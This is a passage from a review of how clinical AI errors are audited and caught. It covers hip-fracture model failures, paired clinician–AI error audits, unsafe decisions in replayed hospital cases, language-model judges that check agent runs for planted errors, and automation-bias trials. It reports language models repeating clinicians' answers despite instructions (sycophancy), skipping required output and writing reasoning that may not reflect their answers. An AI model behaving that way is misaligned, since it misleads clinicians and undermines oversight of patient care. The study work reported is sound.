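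The team then looked for patterns in the ten errors among the 400 Adelaide images. The planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming. The radiologists had a higher AUC than the model in only one subgroup, nine subtle fractures. The team found a pattern only when a radiologist went through the errors one by one and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones. The team went back through all 400 images and found six hips with severe deformities or with Paget's disease, which disrupts how bone renews itself. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

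Three errors in six cases are consistent with a true error rate from about 12% to 88%. The 50% estimate is probably also too high, because the team singled out this group after seeing errors in it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are statistically unreliable and treat them as leads for further study. The suggested response was to monitor patients with deformed hips and, if the problem proved real, exclude them from the system's intended use.

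The model's most surprising error was missing the displaced fracture, where the outer edge of the bone was plainly broken. The subgroup results did not suggest such an error, since the model's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000, higher than the radiologists' 0.990 and 0.946. Presumably the film still ranked above the normal hips but fell below the threshold, as many fractures did at Stanford.

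Radiologists check the hip for a smooth curve along its inner side, called Shenton's line, and the model seemed to pay attention to the same region. The team suggested that the broken pieces may have lined up by chance into a false curve, but said that little could be concluded from a single error of this kind. They found no obvious pattern connecting the other six errors, all of which were missed fractures.

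### Comparing clinician and AI errors case by case

The displaced fracture counts as an easy case because a radiologist judged it to be one. To count AI-only errors, auditors need clinicians' own answers to the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals collect these answers before they adopt a language model, in what they call a paired-error audit. A clinician records a diagnosis and a plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The auditors give a fixed version of the model the same information and score both answers against a reference standard that they chose beforehand. Amoei and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures, which come to the following numbers in 1,000 cases:

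| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 (both right) | 60 (AI-only errors) |
| Clinician wrong | 80 (clinician-only errors) | 15 (shared errors) |

The model could mislead a clinician who would have been right alone in the 60 cases where only the AI was wrong, and could correct the clinician in the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong. In the 15 shared errors, neither can correct the other, and if they give the same wrong answer, their agreement will look like confirmation. Two models can each be right in 90% of cases even if one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other is right where the clinicians are wrong.

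To judge whether 15 shared errors are many or few, the auditors compare them with the number they would expect if the clinician and the model erred independently:

clinician's error rate: 8.0% + 1.5% = 9.5%

AI's error rate: 6.0% + 1.5% = 7.5%

expected shared errors: 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%

observed / expected: 1.5% / 0.71% = 2.1

Shared errors are therefore 2.1 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model if this ratio exceeds 1.2, which here means a shared error rate above about 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is entirely above that threshold, so this imaginary model fails.

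A real audit of this size would usually be inconclusive even if the model was a good partner for the clinician. The authors calculate that a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. To pass, they could share no more than two errors, when seven would be expected from independent errors. Nearly all the other audits would be inconclusive, because independent errors would rarely coincide often enough to fail the test. Even with 20,000 cases, the pair would pass only 60% of the time, and few hospitals could find enough experts to settle the true diagnosis in that many cases. The authors advise a hospital with an inconclusive result to check more cases or restrict the model's use.

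Independence is also a very demanding standard. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. In their example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases (84%) that the clinician gets wrong. If the errors were independent, it would be right in about 88. A hospital might reasonably want a second reader that could correct 84% of its clinicians' mistakes, even though the ratio of 2.1 counts against it.

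The authors also recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm. Such cases are scarce. If a serious outcome occurs in 1% of patients, an audit of 1,000 cases will include only about ten. The authors know of no published table of this kind for a hospital's own cases, with unaided clinicians and a fixed language model.

### Unsafe decisions before a correct diagnosis

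An audit that scores only the final diagnosis can miss earlier errors. Hospital care involves a series of decisions, and a harmful one can come days before the correct diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole series in 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cases from MIMIC-IV (a database of US hospital records), and 108 from ASCENT (a public collection of written cases from several specialties).

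The team replayed each case in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the results available by then and had to decide on tests, treatment and discharge. It never saw the treating doctors' opinions. The team tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four of those on the others. Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of 300 replays, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if following it could foreseeably have caused moderate or severe harm.

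Many replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision. The share was 55.2% for the Chinese hospital (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%), 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. Case length probably explains part of the difference, since the cases averaged 4.8, 5.8 and 2.7 stages respectively and each stage is another opportunity for error. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision.

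The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. For example, a system might fail to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day but still name the right heart condition at discharge. A reviewer who read only the discharge diagnosis would miss the error.

These figures describe what could have happened, since no patient received the advice. The researchers did not test doctors on the same replays, so nobody knows whether doctors' decisions would have been rated better. The ratings are also uncertain. In a pilot, ten raters judged the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look worse than it did at the time, although they were told to judge it on the evidence available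 then.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a system recovers when a supervisor objects. They stopped 150 replays at the first error and let the system continue with different kinds of feedback. The system resolved the error by the next stage in 24.8% of cases when told only that the decision was unacceptable, and in 73.6% when given an explanation of the problem and the right action. But a new, unrelated safety problem followed within two stages in 30.2% of cases with an explanation, compared with 19.7% with only a rejection. The systems sometimes seemed to keep applying the correction after new results had made it out of date, so a supervisor who corrects one decision still needs to check the next ones.

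### Automated error checkers

These audits take a lot of expert time. The sample of 300 replays alone required 4,116 ratings. A language model can rate every decision with far less effort, and Chen and colleagues used one for a first pass. It rated 50.0% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinical raters, so the team based their main results on the human ratings.

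Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, avoided the problem of uncertain ratings by planting known errors. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, looked up test results and ordered drugs in a simulated system of patient records. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, some by agents and some scripted, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The eight kinds of error included choosing the wrong patient, changing a dose tenfold, skipping a required blood test and misreporting a result. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

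A checker that flagged every run would catch every error and be useless. Ghafouri therefore measured discrimination:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of correct runs flagged

A perfect checker would score 1. When the six models saw only the agent's final answer, they scored −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They could not notice a skipped blood test that the answer did not mention. When they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data the record system returned, their average score over all the errors rose to 0.75.

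Misreported results remained the hardest to catch, with a score of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that checkers gave for calling a run safe, and nine of them mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a model adapted for medical use, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size and family missed none.

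Combining all six models raised the score only slightly, from 0.81 for the best model alone to about 0.85, because the models mostly missed the same errors. Adding a simple program with fixed rules helped more. It checked, for example, whether the agent had looked up the required blood result before ordering a drug. The rules caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority vote of the models caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The rules missed every wrong medical code, all of which the majority vote caught, but they caught 70% of the misreported results, twice as many as the vote. A hospital that wants a second checker may therefore gain more from a different kind of checker than from another language model.

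The 97% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. Ghafouri used the same rules to select the correct runs, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Each faulty run contained a single artificial error in a short task, and real errors may be less clear-cut. Even the strongest model's warnings would be correct only 25% of the time if 1% of runs contained an error, and staff may stop reading warnings that are mostly false.

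### What recorded cases leave out

Auditors find the failures they think to look for, plus any that happen to turn up in their cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that auditors will foresee every risk. In the hip audit, auditors found the trouble with abnormal bones only because the sample happened to include six such hips. Experiments with planted errors have the same weakness. Ghafouri's experiment measured how well the checkers detect eight kinds of error, but not how well they would detect any other kind.

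An imperfect reference standard can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model learns from radiologists' reports and so misses the same subtle fractures the radiologists missed. If the auditors also treat those reports as the truth, they will count these shared errors as correct answers. Oakden-Rayner notes that label errors harm a model more when they vary with the type of disease or image than when they are random. An audit that uses the same labels cannot reveal that harm. The hip team reduced this risk by using surgical records and follow-up, but for many conditions no operation confirms the diagnosis.

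Recorded cases also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output. Computer-aided detection, an older form of AI for reading mammograms, did well in preclinical studies, and US screening programmes adopted it widely in the 1990s and 2000s. According to Oakden-Rayner, the expected benefit did not follow, and the software may have harmed patients. The model's answers can also change when it sees a clinician's opinion first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. A hospital could therefore find that a model's errors on old records are independent of clinicians' errors, then lose that independence by letting clinicians enter their opinions before the model responds.

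In the invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians working alone make 95 errors. If they accepted the model's answer whenever it was right and rejected it whenever it was wrong, they would make only the 15 shared errors. If they did the opposite, they would make 155. The audit result is compatible with any total from 15 to 155.

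## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers test which AI answers clinicians accept by giving them cases along with AI output that is sometimes wrong. The researchers usually plant the errors themselves, so they know where each one is, and measure how often the clinicians accept them.

Most of these experiments are about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence is reason to reject it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation. It also notes a newer concern that fluent, confident text from language models makes the bias worse, but it found no study that tested this directly.

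The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. An experiment that compares wrong advice with correct advice will report a gap of 30 points. Half of that gap is the harm done by wrong advice, and the other half is the benefit of correct advice, which these doctors didn't get. To separate the two, researchers have to measure how doctors do without advice, and several experiments leave this out.

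### Wrong advice about diagnoses and images

Doctors with training in AI still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the journal's publisher.

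Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For first-choice diagnosis accuracy, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). If these averages cover all six cases, and the errors did not affect scores in the three cases with sound advice, the differences in the three flawed cases were about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for diagnosis.

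But the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. Twenty hours of training did not remove the problem, but without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced it.

An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger gap. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

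| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment also had no comparison with unaided reading, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. The radiologists would certainly have misrated some of the 12 mammograms without any suggestion, so the wrong suggestions caused only part of the drop. A rating that is off by one category also counts as an error here, even if it would not change the patient's care. Still, inexperienced readers would be very unlikely to get only one mammogram in five right unless the wrong suggestions were swaying their judgment.

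A newer mammography experiment tracked readers' eyes and suggests how this happens. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also fixed their gaze on the cancers less often and for less time. Some of them may therefore have missed cancers because they didn't look closely enough, rather than because they weighed the evidence and then deferred to the AI.

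Researchers can measure how much incorrect AI feedback lowers accuracy by recording each person's answer before and after they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, did this. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). These losses are far smaller than the mammography gap, partly because they don't include the gain that correct feedback would have given. Another reason may be that people are slower to abandon an answer they have already given.

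People sometimes follow an AI system's advice even when they doubt it. In a pilot experiment with short primary care cases, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), which reports the pilot, contrasts it with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues. In that study, dermatologists classifying images relied little on any AI advice, and less on wrong advice than on correct advice. They were specialists doing a familiar task, so they had firm opinions of their own. How often clinicians accept wrong output therefore varies a great deal with who they are and what they are judging, and no single figure from these experiments describes clinicians in general.

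### Errors in drafted text

Checking an AI-written letter differs from weighing a suggested diagnosis because most of the text is usually fine and the error may be a single word. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician saw 18 patient messages with drafted replies, edited the replies and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained an error, either a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission.

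The physicians missed most of these errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately. If those ranges describe the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

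Errors that a model makes by itself are better evidence than planted ones. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October, reports a trial that recorded such errors. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Doctors prepared some of the discharge documents from standard templates. For the rest, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor then checked. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

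The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that nothing in the record supported (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%), leaving the other 16 in the final documents. The assessors judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians was seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. The numbers are small, nearly a quarter of the children dropped out of the analysis, and one abbreviation may account for several of the errors. Even so, the difference between the two correction rates is large, given that the same doctors were checking the same documents for both kinds of error.

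The trial also undermines a common measure of oversight, the share of drafts that doctors edit, because this measure doesn't count the errors they leave in. Doctors in the trial changed 83% of the drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reading carefully. In a way they were, but they still left some errors uncorrected.

Clinicians who check AI drafts can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean comparison in which six emergency physicians wrote 300 discharge notes manually and produced another 300 by editing AI drafts. On a five-point scale, the edited notes scored higher than the manual ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the unedited AI drafts scored higher still for completeness (4.34). The difference between the drafts and the edited notes is slight, and some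 of what the physicians cut may not have belonged in the notes.

### Which errors clinicians miss

An invented statement gives the reader something to question, but an omission does not. A doctor who has just examined a child, for example, will wonder where an unfamiliar symptom in the discharge letter came from. The eye-tracking result fits this, since readers looked less at cancers that the AI system had in effect omitted by failing to mark them.

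There is less direct evidence on omissions in text. TechTarget reports that in a pilot in routine care, physicians flagged omissions in 25% of AI-written summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm. But the 25% includes only the omissions they noticed. None of these studies planted fabrications and omissions of equal importance and compared how many of each clinicians caught, so the view that omissions are harder to catch is still a reasonable guess.

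The evidence on plausibility is stronger. A wrongly expanded abbreviation usually puts a real medical term where the reader expects one. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to check a phrase that reads normally against the notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Another review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports that a deep-learning assistant in pathology improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow incorrect suggestions in hard cases. Clinicians have the least basis for rejecting a wrong answer in such cases.

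Experienced clinicians catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists correctly rated more than twice as many of the wrongly labelled images as inexperienced ones did, but still misrated over half. The clinicians most misled by wrong output also tend to benefit most from correct output. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites the mammography result alongside a Taiwanese study in which AI improved the most junior readers' accuracy the most. In its own data, though, emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points in subtle cases of collapsed lung. If a hospital gave AI only to specialists to protect junior doctors from its errors, the hospital would therefore withhold AI from the people it helps most, and still could not assume that the specialists would catch every mistake.

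### Why assisted clinicians can still do better

Clinicians with AI still often outscore clinicians without it. An analysis of 52 studies in clinical settings, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, with juniors benefiting more than seniors. It also found that the combination rarely achieves full complementarity, in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. According to Amoei and colleagues, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians working with language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. Such a team can still do better than the unaided clinician while falling short of the model.

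Two trials that used the same written cases show how much this varies. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians either ordinary reference sources or those sources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

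Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that the problem was how the physicians and the model worked together. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 give its own diagnoses, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and comment on both. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group.

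The 75% is based on the answers the second-opinion group gave before consulting the AI, so part of their improvement to 82% could come from looking at the case again. The physicians in this trial also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier one, which makes the two trials difficult to compare. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four. Nobody had planted errors, so in these 12 cases the model's ordinary output, or the discussion of it, led a physician away from a better answer. Yet 96% to 97% of the participants said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

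Good averages and bad responses to errors fit together because most outputs are correct:

change in accuracy = (share of correct outputs × gain when correct) − (share of wrong outputs × loss when wrong)

In the radiography study the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 4.8. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, people who responded in the same way would improve by:

0.90 × 13.4 − 0.10 × 4.8 = 11.6 points

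They would break even only if the AI were wrong in about 74% of cases, or 58% for the students. So an experiment that reports only the average will nearly always favour the AI, even if people handle its mistakes very badly.

The calculation relies on two doubtful assumptions, that all errors are equally serious and that people respond in the same way whatever the error rate. Ten extra correct diagnoses of a sprained wrist do not make up for one missed broken neck. People who have seen a system succeed hundreds of times may also check it less, so each error it does make may be more likely to go unnoticed.

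### Who should answer first

If seeing the AI's answer makes clinicians look less carefully, they could commit to their own answer before seeing it. Amoei and colleagues recommend this, or having the clinician and the AI answer in parallel, with any disagreement treated as a warning sign. They want the clinician's independent opinion recorded in every case.

However, the evidence on average accuracy leans towards showing clinicians the AI output from the start. The analysis of 52 studies found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI output together than when they judged first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A likely reason is that people stick to an answer once they have given it. This would make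 them resist correct advice as well as wrong advice, which would lower average accuracy when the system is mostly correct.

These averages do not show which order helps clinicians catch more errors. Researchers would have to compare the two orders on wrong outputs alone, and Everett and colleagues did not plant any wrong outputs. Judging first does not fully protect clinicians from AI errors, because everyone in the radiography study judged first and wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy. A hospital choosing between the two orders faces a trade-off that nobody has measured well, but giving up a little average accuracy for an independent check seems worthwhile where a rare error could kill a patient.

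The order of answering also affects the model. In this trial, the language model often repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second but rarely did so when it answered first. Its recommended next steps also included all of the clinician's in 52% of the sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. The team had not planned this analysis and sampled only 29 cases from each group, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance. The model sometimes repeated the clinician's input despite instructions to disregard it. Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users.

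A physician may take such a "second opinion" as confirmation when it partly repeats their own answer. The obvious fix is to send the model the case without the physician's answer, then show the two opinions side by side. Software should control this step, because the model does not reliably follow instructions. In 10% of the second-opinion cases, GPT-4 also left out the comparison of the two opinions it was supposed to display.

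### Training, warnings and second readers

General warnings about AI errors have had mixed results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. It concludes that warnings reduced how much they adopted its bias. But the tissue, the diseases and the AI were all fictitious, so prior knowledge did not affect the results. The experiments also left out the habits and time pressure that affect doctors reading real scans.

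Telling a doctor that a system is wrong in 5% of cases gives her no reason to doubt its output in a particular case, which is probably one of the other 95%. A warning about the particular output is more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of such a warning with 72 physicians who already had AI training. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

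The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here for any remedy, though the interval runs from a trivial benefit to a large one, and the trial's design does not separate the effect of the test scores from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it is, because the three other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a language model makes an error on its own, others often go wrong in the same place, so the light could be green for an error.

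According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has also suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammography experiment did not test any of these remedies. Simply urging doctors to reconsider may do little. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques for making people question their first diagnosis, did not reduce medical students' errors.

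They propose instead that an independent second clinician decide whenever the first clinician and the model disagree. In their invented audit, this happens in at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, so a second clinician would be needed for about one case in seven. The second clinician would never see the cases in which the first clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer. The scheme also requires recording the first clinician's judgment before they see the model's answer, because a clinician who has already deferred to the model no longer disagrees with it.

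### From simulated cases to ordinary practice

Planted errors are probably far more common than most real ones. They made up half of the recommendations for the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and 22% of the drafted replies. Researchers need this many because paying radiologists to read thousands of images that contain only a few errors would be too expensive. But the high rate could bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice a few blunders may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work. If the errors are too subtle to notice, participants may catch fewer, because a short test may not give them time to learn what kind of mistake the system makes.

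Researchers also have to think of the errors before they can plant them. A planted error is usually one that a person would find believable, such as the diagnosis of a similar disease. The hip system made a different kind of mistake when it missed a plainly displaced fracture, and an experiment that plants only believable errors cannot show whether clinicians would catch it. A radiologist who looked at the film probably would, though the eye-tracking result makes that less certain.

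Written cases give participants all the relevant facts in an organized form. In practice, clinicians have to gather the facts themselves, often while being interrupted, but they can also go back to the patient or ask a colleague. Some participants may be less careful than they would be with a patient, because mistakes in an experiment harm nobody, while others may be more careful because they know they are being scored.

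Clinicians also show this bias in practice, though its size varies. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of patients' electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. A quarter is well below the failure rates in the mammography experiment.

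Other findings suggest that clinicians are more cautious than the simulations indicate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI-drafted replies and nearly always needed to edit them before sending, whereas many of the physicians in the simulation sent erroneous drafts unedited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in real clinics that checked whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy wholesale, but weak evidence about whether they accepted errors, because one wrong statement accepted in a hundred notes would leave no pattern for a classifier to find.

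The paediatric discharge trial avoids several of these problems because doctors were checking real patients' documents for mistakes the model itself had made. The missed errors could be counted only because someone compared each draft and each final document with the child's record. Hospitals seldom do this in ordinary work, so a wrong abbreviation that the doctor misses normally stays in the record, signed by the doctor.

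## Whether explanations help people find errors

A clinician who sees only an AI system's answer has to judge it against everything else known about the patient. An explanation could help by showing that the answer depended on something false or irrelevant. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But "explanation" can mean several things, and each can expose only some kinds of error.

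### What people mean by an explanation

Some models are simple enough for a person to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes scoring systems, which add up a few points for facts such as a person's age. Physicians have devised hundreds by hand, and a computer can also choose the facts and points from data. The explanation is the model itself, so it cannot misdescribe how the model works. To find an error, the reader has to notice that the score counts something it shouldn't or leaves out something that matters for the patient.

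Most image classifiers contain too many numbers for anyone to read, so developers often add a heat map to explain each output after the model produces it. Software calculates how strongly the output would respond to a change in each pixel, then colours the most influential regions. The map shows where those regions are, but not how the model used them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produced nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A heat map can reveal that a model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. It is much less useful when the model relied on the right part but misread it, as the hip fracture system may have done with the displaced fracture.

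A language model can write out its reasoning, but it generates this text like any other, so the text may leave out what actually determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it sounds right. Unfaithful reasoning can still help a clinician find errors. If it says the patient's potassium is normal and the chart shows that it is dangerously high, the clinician has found a mistake, even if that statement did not affect the answer. But if the text never mentions a faulty influence on the answer, the clinician cannot find that influence by checking the text.

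### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain "black boxes" that nobody can read. An after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether today's patient is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that reproduces all the model's outputs can mislead, because it may reach them using different facts.

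Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, though many developers believe they are, when the data is already organised into meaningful items such as blood pressure or age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped her team correct faults in the data, which significantly improved the predictions. This is one project from another field, but hospital records are also messy, and a team that can read its model has a better chance of noticing a wrongly coded blood test.

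Her argument is weaker for X-rays. She accepts that deep learning, which most image classifiers use, brought major gains there and that readability is harder to define for images. But she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so a hospital could see how much accuracy, if any, it would gain from a model it can't read.

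### The comparison with drugs

The opposing argument is that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation, and a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because its staff can't interpret it will miss diagnoses it could have made.

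Readable models can mislead too. Researchers who trained models to predict death from pneumonia found that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. This happened because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. The researchers preferred a readable model, although it was less accurate, because they could find the asthma term and change it before anyone used the model. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and would be dangerous only if doctors used it to decide who needed intensive care. Someone who read the model without knowing how hospitals treated patients with asthma might have concluded that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

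The 2020 guidelines by Liu and colleagues contrast AI with other health interventions partly because people cannot easily explain its errors. The comparison with drugs weakens this concern if explaining an error means knowing the mechanism behind it, because many drugs are no easier to explain. Human judgement is often no easier to explain either, since a doctor may make up the reasons for a diagnosis afterwards.

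A stronger reason to treat AI differently is that its trial results are harder to apply elsewhere. A drug is the same substance in every hospital and human bodies work in broadly similar ways, so a benefit in trial patients is a fair guide to the benefit in others, despite differences in age and other illnesses. An AI system's accuracy also depends on the scanner, how staff record information and the software version. Liu and colleagues list use outside the development setting as a limit on how far AI results generalise. They also warn that small software changes, even unintentional ones, could have serious safety consequences. The hip system missed a far larger share of fractures at Stanford than in Adelaide, and it is hard to think of a drug that would lose so much of its effect at another hospital.

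Doctors can also use partial knowledge of a drug to predict its effects in patients who were excluded from the trial. If they know the kidneys clear it from the body, they can expect it to build up in someone with kidney failure. They rarely know anything comparable about an image classifier.

Hospitals could equally respond to this difference by testing each system where it will be used and retesting it after every update, so the difference does not show that they should insist on explanations. Those who put accuracy first recommend much the same: limiting a system to the tasks it has been tested on, finding the conditions in which it fails, and continuing to check it.

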